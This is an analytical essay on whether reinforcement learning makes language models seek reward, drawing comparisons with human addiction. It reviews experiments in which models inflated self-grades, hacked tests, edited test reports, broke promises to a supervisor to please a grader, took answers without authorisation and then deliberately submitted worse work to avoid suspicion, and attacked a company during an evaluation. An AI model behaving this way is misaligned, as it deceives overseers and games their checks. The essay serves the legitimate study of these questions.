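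*WildTrace* (2026) trained an Olmo 3 model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares eight answers to the same prompt. If two answers pass a programming test and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0, the simplest version of the method gives each passing answer a weight of 0.75 and each failing one a weight of −0.25. The weight applies to the whole answer, including any reasoning the model wrote first.

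Now suppose four of the eight answers include the remark "the tests probably check empty lists". If one of those four passes, and one of the other four does too, the weights on the remark add up to

0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0

and training neither encourages nor discourages it. If both passing answers contain the remark, the total is 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25, or 1, and the model becomes more inclined to think about its tests. A single lucky answer can strengthen irrelevant thoughts, but over many prompts the thoughts that grow are mostly those that go along with success.

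The method also limits each step. With the settings in *WildTrace*, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 27.2 per cent, or down once it has fallen by 20 per cent. A remark that initially appears in one answer in a thousand would need about 26 such rises in a row to appear in half of them. The run's 450 steps were enough for that, but no single episode could have the effect that a first dose of a drug has on some people.

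### A penalty for drifting

In the standard version of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes, training maximises the average of

reward − τ × log(P now / P at the start)

Here P is the probability of the answer, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer receives 0.2 more reward than an honest one, the starting model gives a flattering answer once in a thousand times, and τ is 0.1. If flattery rises to one answer in ten, the penalty on a flattering answer is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. This is more than the extra 0.2 reward, so training reduces flattery until it settles at about 0.7 per cent of answers.

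The penalty limits the effect of small bonuses much better than that of large ones. With a bonus of 1 point, flattery would settle at about 96 per cent. The anchor can also move. *Equilibrate RLHF* notes that developers often train in rounds and measure drift from the start of each one. With a bonus of 0.2, three rounds would raise flattery from 0.1 per cent to about 29 per cent, even though the model would stay fairly close to its starting point within each round.

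People have no exact equivalent, because nothing in the brain compares each new habit with a stored copy of the person at twenty, though old friends may make a similar comparison.

### The case for an adult

Training the larger Olmo 3 model to predict text took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, including training on examples and preferred answers as well as training by reward. By the time it received its first reward, the model could already discuss promises, cruelty and friendship, and it had a usual way of answering. The Olmo 3 variants that went straight from the base model to reward had also been trained on trillions of tokens, but they had not been trained to respond in an assistant's character.

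The concepts a learner already has affect what it learns from a reward. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines someone who runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear. That person can learn to run from large furry animals in general. A newborn would have no such category to extend. Similarly, rewarding a model for admitting a mistake in a program may strengthen its honesty if it already has that concept. A network starting from random weights could learn only something about programs.

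In December 2025, on the blog where he writes as TurnTrout, Turner addressed the combination of pretraining and reward, which he had not analysed in 2022, and withdrew one of his arguments. He had argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early, and that a system would not learn about reward early enough. This still seems to him to fit people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they hear of the brain's reward system, but language models learn about reward before they receive any.

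An adult's knowledge can therefore both help and harm here. The model starts reward training with a good character, much as a grown woman may already love her sister. But it also starts with extensive knowledge of reward and little experience of it, like a woman who read a great deal about dopamine before she had felt much pleasure. The woman's love for her sister also grew out of years of rewarding company, whereas the model's good character came from imitating text that would also have let it imitate a swindler.

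*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another essay from December 2025, treats what a model brings from pretraining as a starting bias that reward then reshapes. It says this bias still substantially influences current models after reinforcement learning. Many models probably finish training without trying certain cheats that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour than the reward alone would suggest. The essay predicts that imitation will matter less as developers train harder on reward.

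There is less direct evidence on this than there appears to be. *Alignment Pretraining* found that text about AI affects a finished model's behaviour, but it left out the stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It is therefore like a study of how childhood shaped people who have not yet been offered the drug.

### Where the comparison with an adult fails

The last column compares the model with a person who has learned from reward.

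| | Person | Language model | Reward-seeking in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing the reward** | Usually feels its effect | Usually never sees it | Less likely |
| **Reading about reward** | Learns facts, seldom cravings | Gets its dispositions from text | More likely |
| **Timing of learning** | While acting | Between episodes, from outside | Slower to start, harder to avoid |
| **Target of learning** | Many kinds of reward | One score, again and again | More likely |
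| **Bodily drives** | Always in the background | None | Less likely to start, harder to stop |

A cocaine user feels the effect within minutes and can connect it with the powder, the dealer and the room. A language model usually doesn't see its score, so it can't come to crave high scores by experiencing them. This protection weakens when the model works as an agent over many steps. If it runs the tests on its work itself and reads that they passed, it sees something very close to its reward while it can still act on that information.

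Reading about a reward may affect a model more directly than it affects a person. Byrnes thinks that hearsay about cocaine hardly changes how a person's brain values the drug. But training a model on text about AIs that chase reward changes the same weights that later determine its answers. Turner suggests that a model could learn the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, come to see itself as a clever AI, and behave accordingly. He also suspects that developers could easily make a reward-seeker on purpose. They could tell the model to maximise its reward while it does various tasks, then train it on the results with that instruction removed, whereas asking a person to crave heroin wouldn't make them crave it. Partly for these reasons, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

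It is harder to say whether the timing of learning makes a model more or less prone to reward-seeking than a person. A drinker's brain learns during the evening, so the first glass can make the second more tempting, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so training can't reinforce a successful cheat until the next update. But a drinker who notices the pattern can pour away the rest of the bottle, while a model can't decline an update. Where cheating earns more reward, a long enough run of training will probably affect a model more reliably than the same temptation affects people. A model's weights usually stop changing after release, whereas people keep learning. If developers start training models continuously during use, that difference will shrink, and the model will have a reward to pursue while it works.

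How narrowly the episodes are focused on one goal matters more than how many there are. Pope estimates that a brain makes more than a billion updates in 20 years. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for ten years smokes 73,000 cigarettes, but also learns from eating, working and talking to people during that time. By contrast, every update to a model during the reward stage is meant to raise its score.

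Redwood Research regards reward-seeking as a natural result of such training, because it is a simple goal that doesn't require reasoning about why reward is useful. *The behavioral selection model* agrees that varied tasks favour a general motive over a collection of separate habits. But it adds that developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one modest motive for each (pass the tests, please the judge) could earn nearly full marks. Training does push models towards reward-seeking, but how strongly depends on how varied the scoring is.

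Because a language model has no body, it lacks both some of the drives that restrain drug use in people and some that encourage it. Hunger and loneliness can interrupt a drug binge, and a model has nothing like them. But people also take drugs because they are bored, anxious or in withdrawal, and a model has no such states between training episodes. If developers penalize the model for drifting from its starting behavior, the penalty can replace a little of the restraint that other drives provide in people.

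*The behavioral selection model* also describes a possible AI closer to a human pleasure-seeker. Training might link some pattern of internal activity to success, much as happiness became linked to success in people, and the AI might come to care about the pattern itself. Such an AI would choose to enter Nozick's experience machine. In most training it would look like an ordinary reward-seeker, because the pattern and the reward would nearly always occur together.

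Adults and models also differ in how reflection affects them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, acknowledges that the original essay left out how deliberation changes what an AI wants. An adult can decide at night to stop drinking and remember the decision in the morning. A model can reach a similar decision by reasoning, but it loses that decision at the end of the episode unless an update strengthens it or the model can save a note. Since updates reinforce whatever scored well, a decision to give up high-scoring cheating is unlikely to last. Reward-seeking is therefore somewhat more likely in a model than in a thoughtful person.

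### Does the algorithm decide the matter?

In a September 2023 note, Turner restricts his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, a class that includes GRPO. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, replies that this class is narrow and largely obsolete, and that it covers neither people nor language models. He says that reward is the target in both, and that this is why models cheat on tests.

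His main argument is the case of the two levers, where a model-free method produces a network that keeps track of where the reward is. That network has memory and sees its past rewards. A basic network without them would go on pulling the old lever after a swap. Suppose the good lever pays 90 per cent of the time and the bad one 10 per cent, and that the chance of a recent swap is 1 in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 9, so after k failures they are

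(1 / 999) × 9ᵏ

which is 0.73 after three failures and 6.6 after four. A network that switches after the fourth behaves as if it had done this sum, although the method that trained it contains no model of levers at all.

Gwern accepts that the reverse also happens. A system that plans can find a good routine and then turn it into a habit that takes little computation, such as "repeat the last choice unless recent rewards are low". So the kind of method used doesn't guarantee whether the resulting behavior is planned or habitual.

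That is a strong objection to inferring a model's goals from the name PPO or GRPO. It applies equally to Gwern's own verdict that language models do aim at reward. If a method of either kind may or may not produce a system that aims at reward, that verdict needs evidence about the models themselves. Cheating on tests is weak evidence, because specification gaming can come from several motives. The lever network also received its rewards as input, which most language models don't, so the example applies best to agents that receive their own test results.

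Human restraint is evidence against Gwern's claim about people. The dopamine researcher who expects clear thinkers to enter the experience machine replies that people do optimise reward, but badly. A critic of that view answers that some very capable people sacrifice reward for what they value most, and nobody has shown that they are miscalculating.

Others argue that the distinction between model-free learning and planning fades as systems get better at generalising. A model-free learner can act like a planner if it has seen behaviour that reaches various goals, knows the current goal and can apply what it has learned to a new case. Neuroscientists test animals for a similar ability by checking whether a rat behaves differently when it is thirsty instead of hungry. Language models seem to pass something like this test, since a model that has just given a long answer can give a short one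 on request without further training.

A model that flexibly pursues a goal supplied by the user isn't necessarily seeking reward. If a prompt says that the grader likes short answers and the model shortens them, it may be seeking reward or just responding to a hint about what the user wants. Good generalisation makes a reward-seeking model more capable, but it doesn't show whether training produced such a model.

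For some systems the algorithm does settle it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves for those with the highest estimated chance of winning, which is its reward. Developers can also have a language model write several answers and then release only the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 1 per cent of answers flatter the user and flattery always scores best. With 16 answers to choose from, the chance of releasing a flattering one is

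1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

The whole procedure now pursues the score, though the network inside it is exactly as inclined to flatter as before.

### What would decide it

Turner has made two predictions that could prove him wrong. The first fails if a published result shows a system that takes the reward in his choice test more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied situations. The choice must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction or examples that tell the system to maximise reward. The choice must also involve an attempt to influence the reward signal itself, so hard-coding the answers to a test would not count.

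His second prediction fails only if the first fails and there is also evidence that training on text about AI did not cause the behaviour. For instance, researchers could repeat the result in a model that had never been trained on such text, or reliably remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI and find that the behaviour persisted.

The second condition matters most for the human comparison. If reward-seeking appeared only in models trained on text about it, people could still be good evidence about what reward does to a learner, and developers could respond by changing the training text. If it also appeared in models trained without such text, that would seriously weaken Turner's case that reward alone rarely produces reward-seekers.

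To isolate the effect of the algorithm, which neither prediction does, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, some with a policy-gradient method and some with a method that plans. Only half the copies in each group would see their past rewards. If those copies became reward-seekers under both methods, and the others under neither, Gwern would be right that the name of the method matters little. Developers would then have reason to be careful about which scores an agent can see while it works.

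## What trained language models reveal about reward-seeking

Researchers can let a language model set its own reward, change its beliefs about what earns reward, and give it the same choice a thousand times, none of which they could do with a person offered heroin. Such experiments have found a lot of cheating, some tampering, and a model that followed its grader's preferences over its developers', but they have not yet found a model that clearly seeks reward for its own sake.

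### A model that sets its own reward

In the simplest case of tampering, an experiment by Africa and Ting, small models graded their own answers. A model might give itself high grades because it is overconfident or because it has been rewarded for high grades. To tell these apart, Africa and Ting compared models whose own grades set their reward with models that graded themselves in the same way but whose reward came from an outside score.

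Researchers measured grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On news summaries, it was about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not, so more than half of the inflation occurred without that incentive. The way accuracy was scored may explain part of this. Each summary was compared with a reference summary, and even a model trained directly on that score reached only about 0.20, so a fair self-grade might look overconfident. Sorting film reviews into positive and negative gives a cleaner comparison, because each answer is either right or wrong. On that task, inflation was about 0.20 when the self-grade set the reward and near zero or negative when it did not.

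Llama-3.1-8B mostly stopped doing the tasks once its reward was the grade it gave itself. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades, but still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward, but this version of the training didn't reward correct answers. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and the training didn't penalise it for doing so.

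This is tampering in the broad sense, but it does not show that either model valued reward, since training simply strengthened whatever had paid.

### Cheating without a reward for cheating

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to cheat using only honest answers, whereas people often assume that a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating by mistake. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simple programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which they counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to hack them, and it hacked them 28 per cent of the time. They then removed every hack that they or another model could find, and trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 honest answers, without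 the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

After this training, the model hacked more often on new, similar problems. Hacking fell when the researchers left the encouragement in the training prompt. They attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of these reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test case was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the wrong tests, then wrote correct code. A comparable person might be a recovering addict who spends an hour each day describing how he could get heroin, and whose friends then praise him for refusing it.

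The effect depended on how much each model hacked before training. After training on the same answers, GPT-4o hacked more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a great deal, hacked less. All three still hacked more than they did when trained with the encouragement left in the prompt.

Turner suggested that training on perfect labels might still go wrong in this way, and he counts the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the thoughts leading up to it. One reader objected that training makes the same written words more likely in whatever way is easiest, which may not be the computation that originally produced them. The researchers also had the model imitate selected answers instead of learning from a numerical reward, and they did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was to blame.

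The hacks are specification gaming. Because the training data contained no successful hack, the model could not have learned from it that hacking is rewarded. A model can therefore cheat more after training without having learned to seek reward.

### Models that think about their graders

Models also reason about reward without being asked to. *Physics of RL* cites examples from Appendix N.4 of Apollo Research and OpenAI's September 2025 paper on training against scheming. Two of the models in that paper also appear in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They are checkpoints, or saved copies, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

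In one hand-picked example, a user asked the late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and tailored their final action to the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, they tailored their action to the grader without openly reasoning about it.

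Answering 4 leaves the reward process intact, so it is not tampering. The answer fits reward-seeking, but the model may also have read the grader's description as an instruction. Turner warns that a model's remarks about getting higher reward have several possible meanings. The model may just mean doing well, or it may be repeating how AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may also seek reward as a means to something else or for its own sake.

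Examining a model's internals provides a little evidence about reward-seeking. Anthropic's researchers found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic's later report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted by a reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes most such awareness as a passive belief that somebody will grade the work. When the researchers suppressed this awareness, the model earned less reward in training, so it did affect behaviour. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in misconduct.

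An earlier Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An agent that only maximised its score on the task would have submitted the correct answers. An agent that expected its developers to check might submit a worse solution, whether it wanted reward or wanted to avoid getting caught for some other reason.

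METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests, and that METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Sol's measured ability depended on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 75 per cent if METR excludes those 20 tasks. Sol's cheating is specification gaming, because learning what a test contains does not change how the test works.

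In August 2026 METR reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation the previous month. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is further evidence that models care about scoring, and the attack shows how much harm that interest can do. But curiosity about a scorer is ambiguous in the same way as remarks about reward. An agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score or because it thinks the scorer defines the task.

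### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To avoid this ambiguity, researchers can change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained copies of the o3 checkpoints on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership demands, not how AI models respond, so a copy could not imitate a model it had read about.

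The researchers then required each copy to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, though it could not finish its programming task without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
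| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that cared only about finishing the task would have broken its promise in both columns, and one that cared only about honesty would have kept it in both. A model that followed its developers would have broken it mainly in the column where the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint broke it mainly in the other column.

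The model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, perhaps because it already assumed so. Telling it that the grader wanted honesty made it honest, like a man who stays sober only while his employer tests his blood. A similar gap appeared in a second scenario, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

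For other tests the researchers used matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code, because nobody has a moral reason to prefer either. They compared how often a feature appeared under the two sets of beliefs with a measure that does not flatten out near 0 or 100 per cent:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the rate when the grader favours the feature and the grader's rival opposes it, and q is the rate when they swap sides. For the broken promises, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these rivals against each other, so the model had not just become more obedient to whatever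 authority it read about. However, the growth in the grader's favour was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

A failure in early trials showed why the rival is necessary. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Without a rival, a model that writes what the grader likes might also be inferring that the user wants the same thing.

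The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. The method also identified models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on programming tasks. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

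This is the best evidence so far of reward-seeking as Apollo Research defines it, and it came from a real training run. But the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the result may not hold for released models. The late checkpoint also did not tamper with anything, and the experiment could not show whether it followed the grader for its own sake or to achieve something else.

### Turner's three claims

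In December 2025, before this result appeared, Turner replied to people who thought that cheating by language models had refuted his 2022 essay. He divided the essay into three claims.

One claim is that reward is not *by definition* what a trained system tries to get. Cheating is not evidence against it. Even if every trained model turned out to seek reward, that would be a discovery about training, not a consequence of what the word "reward" means.

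Another is that a realistic reward function does not represent a goal. The experiment with perfect labels gives this some support, because the model moved away from what the researchers wanted even though they approved exactly the answers they wanted. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers selected answers instead of using a reward function.

The disputed claim is that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. Turner says that almost all observed cheating is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and that his essay was not about this. His main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

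Turner predicted this result, but other views predict it too. A reward-seeking model might not have understood the opportunity, or might have expected punishment. Many models finish training without ever trying the cheats that would have been rewarded. A rate of 8 in 33,000 is also low only for some purposes, because it would mean about 2,400 instances of tampering in ten million similar situations.

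Turner's distinction between gaming and tampering is also hard to apply. One reader mentioned an AI that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer to read zero. Byrnes would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function itself. But if the reading set a reward, changing it is like bending the rubbish robot's bin sensor, which is tampering. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models did much the same when they edited their own test reports. I therefore think "almost all specification gaming" understates what models have done, although neither case shows that a model valued the number.

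Another reader granted that o3 would probably not short-circuit its own reward, but thought that it really wants to "solve the task". In pursuing that goal, o3 sometimes does strange things that nobody rewarded in training. Its idea of solving the task can include interfering with tests, and is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. On this view, models are drifting towards whatever gets scored, which could be nearly as dangerous as wanting reward.

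Whether a model wants its programs to pass tests or wants the reward itself affects what developers should protect, even though a released model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Better tests will improve the behaviour of a model that wants its programs to pass. If the model wants the reward itself, better tests will also give it a stronger motive to go around them, and developers would have to secure the whole reward process. The difference would matter more if models kept learning from reward after release.

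The later result with o3 weakens Turner's summary of the evidence, that language models are, as far as anyone can tell, not trying to maximise their reward. At least one model in training had begun to put what its grader would reward ahead of what its developers wanted. The result does not refute Turner's prediction, because the late checkpoint never had to choose between getting reward without doing a task and doing a task for no reward, and it did not try to influence the reward signal.

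### One training record, several motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why a training record cannot settle the dispute. According to the paper, a motive gains influence over a model when it produces behaviour that leads training to strengthen that motive. Two motives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore gain influence equally, even if they would lead to different behaviour later.

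The essay's example is a programming model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a judge's score. Suppose a task has ten tests worth 1 point each, one test is wrong, and the judge can give up to 5 points.

| What the model wants | Most it earns in training | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | 15 | Does what training would reward, in case training is still going on |
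| **Some distant goal that requires it to stay in use** | 15 | Seeks lasting power to pursue the goal |
| **To pass tests and, separately, to please judges** | 15 | Depends on the two aims, and may be much as before |
| **To write correct programs** | 14 | Writes correct programs |

The first three rows have the same score, though *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that such motives can lead to radically different results after release. A model with the motive the developers intended scores slightly lower, because a correct program fails the incorrect test. That motive might still survive, since training rarely pushes a model all the way to the maximum score. A model could also want to write correct programs but pick up a minor habit of passing bad tests, which would earn it the last point.

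When scores cannot distinguish the possibilities, the essay considers other factors, which conflict. There are vastly more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours the second row. A model that wants reward directly saves effort by skipping the reasoning about why reward is useful, which favours the first row. Separate aims are quicker still but don't help in an unfamiliar task, so varied training may favour reward-seeking. Nobody knows how to weigh these factors against each other, and I would not derive a probability from them.

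The order of events in training may also matter. If graders catch a model cheating a few times early on, it may never try a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. The essay concedes that its approach would predict little if each step of training often depends heavily on the last. Similarly, a frightening first experience with a drug can put someone off for life.

### Giving a language model the choice test

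Researchers could give a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and a copy saved before that training, Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward.

In a sealed environment, the model would solve a problem and then take one final action. It could deliver the working program to the user, but the training system would then record a reward of zero. Or it could write the maximum reward into the file that the training system reads, and the user would get nothing. The researchers would freeze the model's weights until it had made all its choices, so no reward could influence a later choice. They would then train it on the recorded rewards, as promised.

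Two variations would help identify the motive. In one, the model could write only to a log file that training ignores. In the other, the researchers would announce that they will retire any model that takes the reward.

| What drives the model | Reward or program | Ignored figure or program | Reward or program, if taking the reward means retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for its own sake** | Reward | No strong preference | Reward |
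| **Reward as a means of staying in use** | Whichever it expects to keep it in use | Program, if that looks better | Program |
| **A habit of editing score files** | Reward | Figure | Reward |
| **Helping the user** | Program | Program | Program |

The researchers could also use invented documents to teach two copies of the model different beliefs about which of two files sets the reward. If the model seeks reward, each copy should write to the file it was taught sets the reward.

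To prove Turner's prediction wrong, a model would have to choose reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and the variety matters more than the number of trials. Suppose a model takes the reward in 74 per cent of 1,000 trials, spread evenly over 20 kinds of task. If every trial were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points, and the model would be safely above the line. But if its rate varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is roughly

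1.96 × 20 / √20 ≈ 8.8 points

and the true rate could be as low as 65 per cent. Running more trials of the same 20 kinds would hardly help, while adding new kinds would.

The harder problem is that a capable model may recognise the test. When researchers told GPT-5.5 in a prompt that graders and users wanted different things, it treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users. A reward-seeker might also side with the users if it thought the real grader was checking for loyalty to them. Invented documents avoid this problem for now, but one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment expects that more capable models may recognise them as invented. At a minimum, the researchers should deliberately train one model to seek reward and confirm that the test detects it.

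If a model kept taking the reward, even when this led to its retirement, and ignored the figure that training does not use, that would be strong evidence against Turner. Delivering the program would be less informative, because the model might want to help the user, or it might want to stay in use and know what its developers hoped to see. *The behavioral selection model* warns that developers who discard models based on such tests may end up favouring the ones that hide their motives best. It is therefore safer to use the test to learn what training produces than to choose which model to release.
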